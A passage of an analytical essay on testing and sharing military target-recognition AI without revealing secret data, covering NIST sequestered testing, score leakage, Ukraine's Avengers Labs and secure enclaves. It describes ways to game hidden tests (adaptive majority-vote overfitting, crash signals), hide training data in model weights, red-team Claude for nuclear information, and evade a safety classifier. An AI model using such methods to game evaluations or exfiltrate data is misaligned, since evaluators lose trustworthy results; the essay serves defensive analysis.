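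As the object-detection experiments showed, choosing pictures well usually adds a few points at most. The tools also have a weakness with radar. DataEval finds gaps by using an existing network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then looking for pictures with few close neighbours. If that network was trained on unsuitable pictures, the results reflect its limits instead of the gaps in the data. A network trained on ordinary photographs may be poor at measuring which radar pictures are alike.

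A tool that finds gaps in data therefore adds a little to military capability, but much less than the data that would fill those gaps. Because the code is public, the United States gives up almost nothing more by helping a rival use it.

### A list of warning signs in place of nuclear secrets

The clearest recent case of replacing secret data comes from outside target recognition. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, worked with the AI company Anthropic on a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The NNSA's knowledge of what makes a question dangerous was partly classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so each had information it could not share with the other.

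NNSA staff spent a year trying to draw dangerous information out of Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of indicators that separate concerning conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that allowed them to share it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and wrote artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, to test it (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The NNSA checked the classifier's answers against the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

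In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were concerning. If there were 300 in all, only about 80 were harmless, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3 percent. That rate would be a serious problem in real use, because almost all conversations are harmless. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the artificial prompts for training as well as testing, so the scores may also be somewhat inflated.

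When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some real conversations in which people were only discussing the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. Anthropic reports that the classifier still performed well and that it caught the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. But the company gives no error rate for real traffic to compare with the test figures.

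The scheme protected what both sides needed to protect, and it produced a working tool. It would be harder to copy for weapons that search for vehicles. A modern language model has already learned a lot about nuclear physics and ordinary speech, so a short list can direct it. A neural network that processes radar data has no comparable background, and nobody can teach it a launcher's signature by describing the launcher in words. The partners were also a government and a company in the same country, whereas a rival that received the NNSA's list could use it to word questions that avoid the classifier.

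### Harmless or informative

Suppose country A fears that country B's drones will mistake its fuel lorries for launchers, and offers B a test set. A can include pictures of ordinary lorries without much worry. But the set also needs launchers, because a recogniser that never labelled anything a launcher would pass a test on lorries alone. A will not send pictures of its own launchers, so it has to choose a stand-in.

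| Stand-in | What B's engineers could learn | What a good score would support |
|---|---|---|
| A block like SLICY | Nothing about launchers | B's radar and image processing work |
| A civilian lorry with a steel tube on its bed | How to pick out lorries with long loads | B's recogniser can separate similar vehicles |
| An invented launcher with realistic proportions | Roughly how launchers look to radar | B's recogniser can probably tell launchers from lorries |
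| An exact replica of A's launcher | Nearly everything that pictures of the real one would teach | B's recogniser can find A's launcher in the conditions tested |

Further down the table, the test gives better evidence and the pictures become better training material, for the same reason. Shaya's network got 26 percent right across a 45-degree gap in viewing angle, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If switching from the stand-in to the real launcher had a similar effect, a network trained on the stand-in would recognise the real launcher about a quarter of the time, which gives A some protection. But the same network might score 95 percent on the stand-in, and anyone who relied on that score would greatly overestimate how often it would recognise the real launcher.

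If B has trained its drones to recognise real launchers, they may not recognise an invented one. B would have to train a new version on the stand-in and submit that for the test. The score would be evidence about B's engineers and their methods, but B's fielded drones would still carry the old weights.

Testing against a substitute can overstate a simulator's accuracy, even when the object is identical. Yue and Xu compared their simulated pictures of SLICY with those from the commercial simulator and found similarities between 0.85 and 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. They then compared their pictures with MSTAR's real ones from 303 directions, after adjusting the size and position of the simulated block to fit, and the average similarity was 0.77. Most of the bright points that their software predicted were in the real pictures, but it predicted only 57 percent of the bright points in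 those pictures. In one comparison it missed a reflection that may have come from the hollow cylinder. The viewing conditions differed between the two sets of comparisons, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Yue and Xu did not compare their simulated pictures of the ship and the bomber, which are far more complicated than SLICY, with real radar pictures.

Resemblance matters less if the test is of how the drone handles unfamiliar objects. The Air Force's experimental targeting programme was dangerous partly because of its false confidence. A could show B's drone an invented vehicle that matches nothing in anyone's library and check whether the drone's confidence falls, and B would learn nothing about A's launchers. But a bizarre object is easier to reject than a fuel lorry that looks a little like a launcher, so a pass would be only weak evidence that the drone would also reject the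 lorry.

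## What does a developer learn when only the test score comes back?

Country A could test country B's recogniser on real launcher pictures instead of a stand-in. B would send its recogniser to A, which would keep the pictures at home, run the recogniser on them and return only the results. This is sequestered testing, and the pictures are sequestered test data, which the developers of the tested system never see. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, has tested face recognition software this way for two decades, and developers from China and Russia have taken part.

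### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006* lists algorithms from 22 organisations in 10 countries. The entrants included Peking University, Tsinghua University and Rafael, an Israeli arms maker.

The tests now run continuously. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes the procedure. A developer signs an agreement and sends NIST a program containing its trained weights. NIST runs the program on a few sample pictures to check that it gives the same answers as on the developer's machine. It then times the program, runs the full test and publishes a report. The program may not adapt to the test pictures or contact another computer. If it tries to contact one, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.

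*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) describes a test on six sets of photographs, including mugshots, visa-style portraits and pictures from airport immigration lanes. NIST shares none of them with developers, partly because developers rarely see their customers' pictures either. NIST also tests software on photographs of child abuse, which it could not share in any case because they are illegal to possess in most countries. It tells developers only what makes these photographs difficult, such as odd head angles and faces partly hidden by hair or objects. A military tester has a similar problem with secret radar signatures.

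Each developer may send one submission to NIST's face technology tests every four months. Grother and colleagues say the limit saves computing and slows developers' efforts to tune their software to the test data. *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a NIST page last updated in April 2025, still lists the limit for the main tests.

NIST reports error rates for each set of pictures and for particular population groups and types of image, along with running time and memory use. In a 2019 study, NIST ran nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images and found that most were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. Developers can use such results to find and fix weaknesses, and buyers can use them to avoid unsuitable software.

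### Chinese and Russian firms in an American test

Chinese and Russian firms have often done very well in NIST's Facial Recognition Vendor Test. Biometric Update's *YITU takes top spot on NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard* reports that the Chinese company YITU ranked first in 2018 for the second year running, and that Chinese and Russian organisations took the next four places.

In 2019 the US senator Brian Schatz drafted a bill to exclude companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). One analyst thought it almost certain to pass eventually, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics companies from China and Russia could be banned from NIST FRVT*. But Chinese firms continued to take part. In the 2021 report by Grother and colleagues, SenseTime of China and NEC of Japan led one of the hardest comparisons, a search for a person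 among 12 million. When the software was allowed to wrongly name somebody in at most one in a thousand searches for people who were not in the database, these two missed between 3 and 5 percent of the people who were in it. All the other leading algorithms missed more than 8 percent.

In March 2024 the Chinese company Megvii tied for first place in a NIST face recognition test on visa photographs. By then it was on two American blacklists, including the Pentagon's list of companies accused of supporting China's army, according to ID Tech's *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST's Latest FRTE Report* (2024). The Pentagon's list bars companies from competing for its contracts but does not ban them outright, according to Biometric Update. In March 2026 Biometric Update still counted China's CloudWalk among the most accurate of more than 350 entries. NIST has since tightened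 entry to its one-to-many test, in which algorithms search a database. Newcomers must first reach a minimum accuracy at comparing two photographs, according to Singal's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026).

The tests may have helped these firms choose between versions of their software, and a high rank is good advertising. The tests probably contributed little to the underlying technology. Developers told Grother and colleagues that the large gains in accuracy came from deep convolutional neural networks, a method that was already public. The United States also benefited, because it learned how good the Chinese and Russian software was.

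### How much information is in a score?

Suppose A's test set has 10,000 radar pictures of ten vehicle types, and A returns only the number that B's recogniser got right. This number has 10,001 possible values, from 0 to 10,000. A result with m possible values carries at most

log₂(m) bits,

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Here the maximum is about 13 bits. The full labels could hold far more, since each picture has ten possible answers, which gives 10,000 × log₂(10), or about 33,000 bits.

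| What A returns for 10,000 pictures | Most it can carry (bits) |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 |
| Accuracy to the nearest whole percent | 7 |
| Exact accuracy | 13 |
| Pass or fail in each of 50 conditions | 50 |
| Exact accuracy in each of 50 conditions of 200 pictures | 380 |
| Right or wrong for each picture | 10,000 |
| The correct label for each picture | 33,000 |

B would need at least 2,500 exact scores to recover every label. On NIST's schedule of three submissions a year, this would take more than 800 years. With scores broken down by 50 conditions, the minimum drops to 87 submissions, or 29 years.

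Even the full labels would be useless for training without the pictures. A 128-by-128-pixel radar picture at eight bits per pixel takes up 131,072 bits before compression, and the 380-bit breakdown is less than 0.3% of that. Sequestering the test set therefore keeps developers from adding it to their training data, which would be its most damaging use.

The limit applies to everything that leaves the tester's computers, including by accident. If a program crashes, NIST emails the developer whatever diagnostic information it has, and it also publishes running times. A hostile developer could use either as a signal. Suppose B writes its software to crash whenever it sees B's newest launcher. B would then learn from a single crash that A has radar pictures of that launcher, and could change the launcher's appearance. The crash conveys only one bit, so the number of bits leaked is a poor measure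 of how useful a leak is. A could reduce this risk by fixing the running time and counting a crash as a wrong answer without reporting it.

### How to fit a test without seeing it

Repeated scores can also mislead the tester. Suppose a test asks only whether each of 10,000 pictures shows a launcher, and half of them do. B sends a program that guesses at random but always gives the same answer to the same picture. It will get about 5,000 right, give or take 50. B submits 1,000 such programs, each with different guesses, and reverses the answers of any that scored below half. Each program is now right on about 50.4 percent of the pictures. B then submits a final program that takes a majority vote of the 1,000.

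The vote scores about 60 percent on the test, though it would score 50 percent on new pictures. With k submissions and n test pictures, the false gain is roughly

0.32 √(k/n)

as long as k is much smaller than n. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt describe this kind of attack in *The Ladder* (2015). An honest developer can produce a weaker version of it by accident, by keeping every change that raises the score and dropping every change that lowers it.

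NIST's limit of three submissions a year works well against this attack, since ten years of submissions would inflate the score by only 1.7 points. But a state could enter through many companies at once. A government could easily arrange the organisational email address and real web presence that NIST requires.

The number of bits returned also sets a limit on how far a score can mislead. If B chooses its recogniser before it has seen any results, there is a 95 percent chance that the score on 10,000 randomly chosen pictures is within 1.4 points of the true accuracy. After B has received b bits, it could respond in up to 2^b different ways, and the tester has to allow for the one that happens to fit the test best. The possible error becomes

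ε = √((b ln 2 + ln 40) / 2n)

The worst-case error, ε, is 2.5 points after one exact score and 11.6 points after one breakdown into 50 conditions. The actual error will usually be much smaller, but a tester who has returned a detailed report can no longer rule out a large one from the mathematics alone.

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, is to return less. The tester keeps the lowest error rate so far, R. When a new submission has error rate e, the tester applies this rule:

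if e < R − η, then R becomes e, rounded to the nearest multiple of η; otherwise R stays the same

The step η might be one percentage point. A developer who fails to beat the record by at least that much learns only that it failed. After k submissions, the reported record differs from the best true error rate by at most about

(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3),

leaving out a constant. With a million pictures and 100,000 submissions, this is about 3 points, whereas √(k/n) is 32. With 10,000 pictures and 30 submissions, the Ladder's limit is 11 points and √(k/n) is only 5.5, so its guarantee adds nothing to a strict limit on submissions. The Ladder also suits competitions better than safety work. If B fixes a dangerous fault and its overall score drops slightly, the tester will report the old record and tell B nothing about the new version.

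Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues proposed another method in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). The developer has a training set and the tester has a hidden set drawn from the same source. For each question, the tester compares the result on the training set, a_train, with the result on the hidden set, a_hidden:

if |a_train − a_hidden| is below a threshold, return a_train; otherwise return a_hidden plus a small random error

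The tester also varies the threshold slightly at random. When the two results agree, the answer reveals almost nothing about the hidden set, because the developer could have calculated it alone. Only questions on which the results disagree use up the hidden set. If B of k questions are answered from the hidden set, the tester needs roughly √B · ln(k) / τ² hidden examples to answer all k to within τ, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Increasing k from a thousand to a million only doubles ln(k).

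Dwork and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 invented records with random labels, so no classifier could do better than 50 percent on new data. When an analyst kept the 500 features that looked most useful in both the training set and an ordinary hidden set, the classifier scored over 63 percent on the hidden set. With the method, the reported score stayed close to 50 percent.

The method suits rivals poorly because it needs a training set that resembles the hidden one. To use it with launcher pictures, A would have to give B other launcher pictures taken under the same conditions, which A was trying to avoid.

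In practice, people who are not trying to cheat seem to overfit less than the theory allows. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs, Sara Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied more than a hundred competitions on the Kaggle website. Competitors saw their scores on one part of the hidden data as they worked, and the organisers used another part for the final ranking. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the first part. Competitors had a reason to be careful, since only the final ranking earned a prize. A government that wanted a certificate for its drone would care more about the score it saw while working.

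### Hidden tests for language models

Sequestering test data is harder when the developer will not hand over the system. Companies usually keep the weights of their best language models on their own servers, so a tester has to send the questions there. Even if the tester withholds the answers, the company could log the questions, work out the answers and train on them. Grother and colleagues mention the same exception for face recognition, where a developer that runs its software in its own cloud receives its customers' pictures.

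The organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids, keep two hidden test sets. They use the private set only for programs that run offline on computers the organisers control. They use the other set for commercial models that run on company servers, and call it "semi-private" because the companies may have kept the questions.

Even ARC's private test set leaked a little information through its scores. François Chollet, Mike Knoop and colleagues acknowledge in *ARC Prize 2024* that several competitions used the same 100 private puzzles and returned roughly 10,000 scores. If each score was a number from 0 to 100, together they could have revealed as much as 67,000 bits of information. The scores were spread across many teams, so no single team could have used them all, but the organisers still saw a risk of overfitting. They released a harder version with new hidden puzzles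 in 2025.

The dispute over FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, was about who owned the questions. The research group Epoch AI built it with OpenAI's funding, which it made public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the arrangement. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions under a verbal agreement not to train on them, while Epoch AI kept some back as a check. The released version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI suggested several innocent explanations, including more computing power in OpenAI's test and a different selection of problems. OpenAI's access made its own score harder to trust, though the gap does not show that OpenAI trained on the questions.

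Results from Chatbot Arena, another hidden test, suggest how much a developer can gain from seeing the questions. The public website sends a user's question to two anonymous models and asks which answer is better. Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and that companies could choose to publish only their best results. They also trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on questions similar to the Arena's. Its win rate was 23.5 percent with no Arena conversations in the training data and 49.9 percent when they made up 70 percent of it. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper, but the experiment suggests that a company that receives many test questions can improve considerably on similar ones.

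In July 2026 NIST began a wider programme in which outside owners supply test data and developers supply models. NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral host for data that owners do not want to make public, and anyone who accepts the rules may take part. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the first three tests cover quantum devices (641 questions), human genetics (10,000) and images of public emergencies (3,000). NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that is not classified. It plans to accept operational data in the same category, but the programme does not cover classified signatures. The overview lists only one example model so far, an open one, so it is not yet clear whether companies will submit the models they keep secret.

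### What a military developer would have to hand over

Face recognition companies accept NIST's terms because a good result helps them sell software. Grother and colleagues note that the entries are prototypes from research laboratories, so a company need not reveal the exact product it sells. An air force that submitted its drone's recogniser would gain no customers and risk much more.

The tester could copy the recogniser, because the computer running it normally holds its weights in memory. The tester could also run it on millions of altered pictures to find which netting pattern makes a launcher look like a lorry. Sequestered testing would then protect A's test set but expose B's weapon. Secure enclaves, protected parts of a processor that can hide the recogniser from the computer's operator, might reduce this risk.

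B would also have to trust A's score. B cannot see the pictures, so it cannot tell whether A mislabelled some or chose unusually difficult ones to make B's drone look unsafe. Chinese firms accepted NIST's scores in a commercial field where NIST had a reputation to protect. The Pentagon would have less credibility with China's armed forces if it announced that a Chinese drone had failed.

The test results that are most useful for safety are also the most useful for building weapons. If A reports only that B's recogniser was right on 94 percent of the pictures, B learns very little that would help it improve the drone, and nothing about why the recogniser mistakes lorries for launchers. If A also reports that the recogniser marks 38 percent of fuel lorries as launchers in woodland seen from a steep angle, B's engineers know which pictures to collect, and the drone may stop attacking those lorries.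 The engineers also learn that A has tested woodland and steep angles, which may reflect where A expects to hide its launchers.

Even if A reports only the recogniser's mistakes about civilian vehicles, and not how many launchers it found, B could use that feedback to reduce those mistakes and then lower the recogniser's threshold to find more launchers.

A pass-or-fail result gives B the least help. A could run B's recogniser once on 3,000 civilian lorries and announce only whether it wrongly marked any of them. A pass would support the claim that the recogniser wrongly marks no more than one lorry in a thousand in those conditions, as long as the test also included launchers. After a failure, B's engineers would have to find the fault themselves. If they resubmitted until they passed, the pass would be weaker evidence, and A would need 3,000 new lorry pictures for each attempt.

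## Can a partner train on battlefield data it never receives?

A developer learns very little from a test that returns only a score. Ukraine offered partners much more in 2026, when it opened its combat footage to them. Their engineers can train a model on the footage, using computers that Ukraine controls, and put the model in their own drones, but they cannot take the footage away.

Foreign governments and companies wanted access to Ukraine's battlefield footage because it shows a model how vehicles and people look and behave in a real war, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine to Share Battlefield Data to Allies, Fueling AI-Driven and Defense Systems* reported that Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, had promised in January to give allies access.

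### Two platforms and a set of rules

Brave1 Dataroom opened the same month to Ukrainian companies that pass a security check. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes a collection of ordinary and thermal pictures of flying targets, including Russia's Shahed attack drones, held on software from the American company Palantir. Companies can train, test and validate models there for tasks ranging from recognising a drone to steering an interceptor into it. More than 100 have gained access, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The pictures cover different weather, times of day and sensors, as a good test set should.

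Because the ministry runs the computers, it could keep some pictures out of every company's training, use them only for testing, and enforce the separation itself. That is harder for a state that hands out copies of a test set. The ministry's announcements do not mention setting pictures aside this way.

Cabinet Resolution No. 310, adopted on 12 March, set the terms for wider access. According to *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026), a summary by the law firm Asters, companies may use the ministry's software to train, configure, test and assess AI models. Foreign defence authorities may join under a treaty or an access agreement. The resolution forbids direct access that would let a user extract, copy or pass on the contents of the ministry's databases.

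Avengers Labs, the platform that foreign partners can join, holds 5 million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most of the frames come from Delta, the Ukrainian forces' battle-management system, and the ministry keeps adding new ones.

The ministry says that a system trained on these frames detects 70 percent of enemy targets in real time, across more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. This figure is recall. The ministry does not report precision, so readers cannot tell whether the system marks ten or a thousand wrong objects for every 70 real targets it detects. Precision matters more for assurance, because the wrong marks may include civilian vehicles. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reports that nobody outside the system has audited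 the ministry's numbers.

Britain signed an agreement on access to Ukraine's AI training platform on 24 August 2026, and a month later its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for it. The ministry particularly wants drones that keep working when radio links or satellite navigation fail, Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. A defence source confirmed that Britain was considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions", according to Rozouvan (2026) in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*.

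Both governments call Britain the first foreign partner, which is true of Avengers Labs, but Livingstone notes that Ukraine had already given allies training data from combat. DroneXL reports an April partnership with Germany built on Delta.

### What stays and what leaves

Suppose a British company makes a drone that must keep following a tank after jamming cuts the operator's radio link. The company brings a small detector to the platform, perhaps one it has already trained on public photographs. The training frames are anonymised and not recent, so that they do not endanger troops still fighting.

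Training then runs inside Ukraine's secure environment, where the algorithm adjusts the company's weights to reduce the detector's errors on Ukrainian frames. After many thousands of steps, the detector can pick out a tank under netting. The company tests the detector on other frames, corrects what it can and installs the finished weights on its drone, while the frames remain in the secure environment.

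| Item | Where it ends up |
|---|---|
| Annotated frames | On the platform |
| Test scores | With the company, which uses them to improve the detector |
| Trained weights | On the company's drones |
| What the engineers learned about training on combat footage | With the company |

In an invented but realistic example, an archive of 5 million frames at 200 kilobytes each takes up 1 terabyte. A detector trained on it, with 3 million weights of 16 bits each, takes up 6 megabytes. Only the detector has to leave, and it is about 170,000 times smaller than the archive. It still releases far more data than a test score would, since its weights take up 48 million bits and an exact score on 10,000 pictures carries at most about 13.

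Ukraine keeps some legal control over the resulting models. Asters explains that AI models developed in the project count as military goods, as databases do, and that the ministry needs authorisation from Ukraine's export control service to export them. Enforcing this requirement is much harder once a copy of the weights is in another country.

### Who gets in, and what Ukraine gets back

A company's owners and managers must have no ties to Russia, and the company must own no business there. It must not be under international or Ukrainian sanctions, or be located or operate in occupied territory. The Ministry of Defence reviews a proposal within 30 days. The agreement that follows sets out the territory and period of use, the confidentiality and liability terms, and how Ukraine will monitor compliance.

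The rules for foreign defence authorities exclude Russia, countries with serious gaps in their money-laundering controls, listed offshore zones, and countries under EU restrictions on arms transfers. The last group may include China, on which EU leaders declared an arms embargo in 1989. This screening can keep out a company with Russian owners, but it cannot stop an approved company's employee from later selling the weights.

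Ukraine gets new weapons from the arrangement. More than 30 Ukrainian companies already use Avengers Labs, and three developments tested there are in use on the battlefield, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform*. Ukrainian companies use the platform's intellectual property for free, but a foreign company's agreement can require payment.

British universities, researchers and technology companies are helping Ukraine, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. One joint project explores low-power chips for drones. Another applies data from the front away from the battlefield, combining Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor. The sensor will first protect a British defence site from protesters and hostile actors, and the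 British government suggests it could later be used for prisons and railways.

The British government also cleared the missile maker MBDA to release classified information about British parts of the SCALP cruise missile, so that Ukraine can assemble it. DroneXL treats this as part of what Britain gave in exchange for the data. The British announcement mentions the release and the data together but does not describe them as an exchange.

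Keeping the frames on the platform protects Ukraine's position in such bargains. Ukraine can sell a copy of a dataset to each partner only once, and any partner could pass it on. Access agreements are non-exclusive and run for a fixed term, so Ukraine can offer the same frames to many partners and charge them again later. Partners have a reason to return because Russian crews change their vehicles, and a detector trained on last year's footage becomes less accurate. Control of the frames is valuable to a country that, according to UNITED24 Media, cannot match Russia's output of shells, missiles or airframes.

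### Could a partner rebuild the frames from the model?

Trained models leave the Ukrainian ministry's secure environment, and their weights can store pieces of the training data. The ministry therefore goes too far when it says the environment completely rules out downloading the data or transferring it outside.

An honestly trained recogniser usually reveals little about its training data. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information*, Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart (2015) recovered faces from a face recogniser by searching for the picture that made it most confident of a given name. The faces were recognisable, but they were blurred likenesses rather than copies of photographs. The same attack on a vehicle recogniser would produce something like an average T-72, which a partner would have no need to extract.

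Niv Haim, Gal Vardi and colleagues (2022) got closer to real copies in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovering some of the actual training pictures from the weights alone. Their networks were small and had learned from only a few hundred pictures. A detector trained on millions of frames has far less room to store each one.

A dishonest partner is a bigger problem. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Congzheng Song, Thomas Ristenpart and Vitaly Shmatikov (2017) studied almost the same situation, in which a data owner runs someone else's training code on a computer the code's author can't see, and the author later receives the model. The researchers wrote code that hid training data in the model's weights while keeping the model about as accurate as an ordinary one. One method overwrites the last digits of each weight with the data, since those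 digits barely affect the model's answers.

A partner could smuggle out 30 frames in the 3-million-weight detector. If training stores each weight in 32 bits and the detector needs only 16 of them, the other 16 can hold 6 megabytes of hidden data in total. A model with a billion weights could hide 10,000 frames, or 0.2 percent of the archive. A drone's computer can seldom run a model that large, so the ministry could limit the size of exported models with little effect on partners. It could also round the weights before release, which destroys anything hidden in the last digits. Rounding would not remove data hidden by another of Song and colleagues' methods, which uses whether each weight is positive or negative.

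A stronger defence is for the ministry to run its own training code and add random noise to every update, after limiting how much any one frame can contribute. Martín Abadi, Andy Chu and colleagues (2016) developed this approach in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. If M is the training procedure and D and D′ are two sets of frames that differ by a single frame, it guarantees for any set S of possible models that

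P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

where δ is tiny and a smaller ε gives more protection. With ε = 1, including one frame can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, though, so the ministry would need to protect whole flights, which takes more noise and makes the detector less accurate.

Asters' summary lists monitoring and confidentiality terms but no inspection of the weights. On this evidence, a partner could probably smuggle out a few frames, but getting the whole archive out would be very hard.

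Image generators need more caution than image recognisers. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini, Jamie Hayes and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 175 million images from the captions of 350,000 heavily repeated training images. The model produced near-copies of about a hundred of those training images. The British and Ukrainian governments plan joint research on synthetic data, and a generator trained on combat footage might occasionally reproduce a real frame.

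### Keeping the data and keeping the capability

Even if the frames were perfectly protected, the partner would still gain the capability, because the platform exists to transfer it. Differential privacy hides whether a particular picture of a tank was in the training set, but not what a thousand pictures of that tank have in common, which is what the detector has to learn.

In the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, the partners promise to respect each other's sovereignty over data, but also to extend the partnership's "outputs" to trusted allies by mutual agreement. A third country could therefore receive a detector trained on Ukrainian frames without dealing with the platform. The declaration is not legally binding, so protection depends on access agreements and export rules.

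A company can also use its finished detector to label its own drone footage, then train a new model on that footage. Self-labelling added only two points in the experiments by Robicheaux and colleagues, but here the labels would come from a detector trained on millions of combat frames, so the gain might be larger. Ukraine could forbid this but would struggle to notice a breach. Russian engineers may also recover the weights from drones that crash behind enemy lines, and use them to search for netting or paint that defeats the detector.

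Whether an asset leaves its owner's computers is a poor guide to how much capability others gain from it. The United States published thousands of radar images in the MSTAR dataset, but nobody could build a working seeker from them alone. Ukraine releases no frames through Avengers Labs, but it helps partners build detectors that work in a current war.

The scheme would not help a state that wanted to make a rival's drones safer without making them more effective. If country A let country B's engineers train models on pictures of A's launchers inside a secure environment, no pictures would leave, but B's drones would still get better at finding the launchers. A could allow only testing, but that would be a score-only test, with the weaknesses already described.

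Ukraine has a clear interest in safer Russian drones. DroneXL reports that a Russian AI drone chose a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on its own in July and killed three civilians. The article concludes that the footage should go to accountable militaries with rules of engagement. But a scheme that improves its users' weapons can't also be open to the opposing army.

### How far such footage has already spread

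Russia says it now has a platform of its own. *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported on 12 October that the Russian defence ministry gives drone developers access to processed video from combat flights. The ministry says that more than 40 organisations have joined and that encryption and authentication protect the data. Sputnik reports neither the number of frames nor any results, and no independent evidence supports the ministry's account. The claim is plausible, since Russia also flies many drones with cameras. Excluding Russian companies from Avengers Labs denies them Ukraine's labels and its footage of Russian equipment, but not combat footage in general.

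Companies sell such material too. Enabled Intelligence, the American firm with the large labelling contract from NGA, has added more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war to a dataset for military AI, according to *Half a Million Hours of Ukraine Drone Footage Added to AI Dataset* (Zavadska, 2026). NATO and Ukrainian users can access the dataset. Hours of video are not comparable with annotated frames, because most of a flight may show empty fields and somebody still has to label the rest.

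A NATO country's developer gains less from Avengers Labs because it could train on the commercial collection's footage of the same war. The Ukrainian platform can still offer labels made for military use and frames from recent fighting. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Permits Partners to Develop AI Based on Its Own Data* lists constantly updated data among the platform's features, and an archive cannot show vehicles that Russian crews modified after it was bought.

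## Can a test be run while each side hides its part?

A company that trains on Ukraine's frames brings its model to computers run by the Ukrainian ministry, and a face recognition firm sends its program to NIST. In both cases one side hands its model to the other. Suppose country A wants to test country B's launcher-recognition model on real pictures of launchers. A will not send the pictures and B will not send the weights, so they need a test in which neither sees the other's part.

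*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the same problem between the makers and testers of language models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, so their owners guard the weights closely.

Engineers have worked on two ways to keep each side's part secret during a test. One is to put both parts into a machine that neither side can look inside. The other is to use cryptography, so that the two parts are never together in readable form.

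### How a secure enclave runs a hidden test

A secure enclave hides its contents from the machine's operator and can prove what code it runs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proof relies on a private signing key, which each chip derives from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory.

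A test of B's recogniser could then run as follows.

1. A and B agree on a program that loads the pictures and the weights, computes the score and prints only "pass" or "fail".
2. One of them starts an enclave with this program. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anything in the software changes.
3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and the chip signs a report containing the hashes and the new public key.
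4. Each country checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the agreed program. Each also supplies a random number that has to appear in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. If everything matches, A and B send their pictures and weights through encrypted channels that only this enclave can open.
6. The program runs and releases the result. The enclave shuts down and the memory key disappears with it.

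The comparison in step 4 works only if each country can compile the program's public source code and get exactly the same file. Otherwise a hash can show that the software has not changed, but not what it does.

B may also want to hide the code that runs its recogniser. In Trask and colleagues' arrangement, a party can hide parts of its code, and the enclave guarantees that those parts call only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out, so A could approve B's code without reading all of it. B's code could still leak data through the score, but a single pass-or-fail result carries only one bit.

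### Pilots with real secrets

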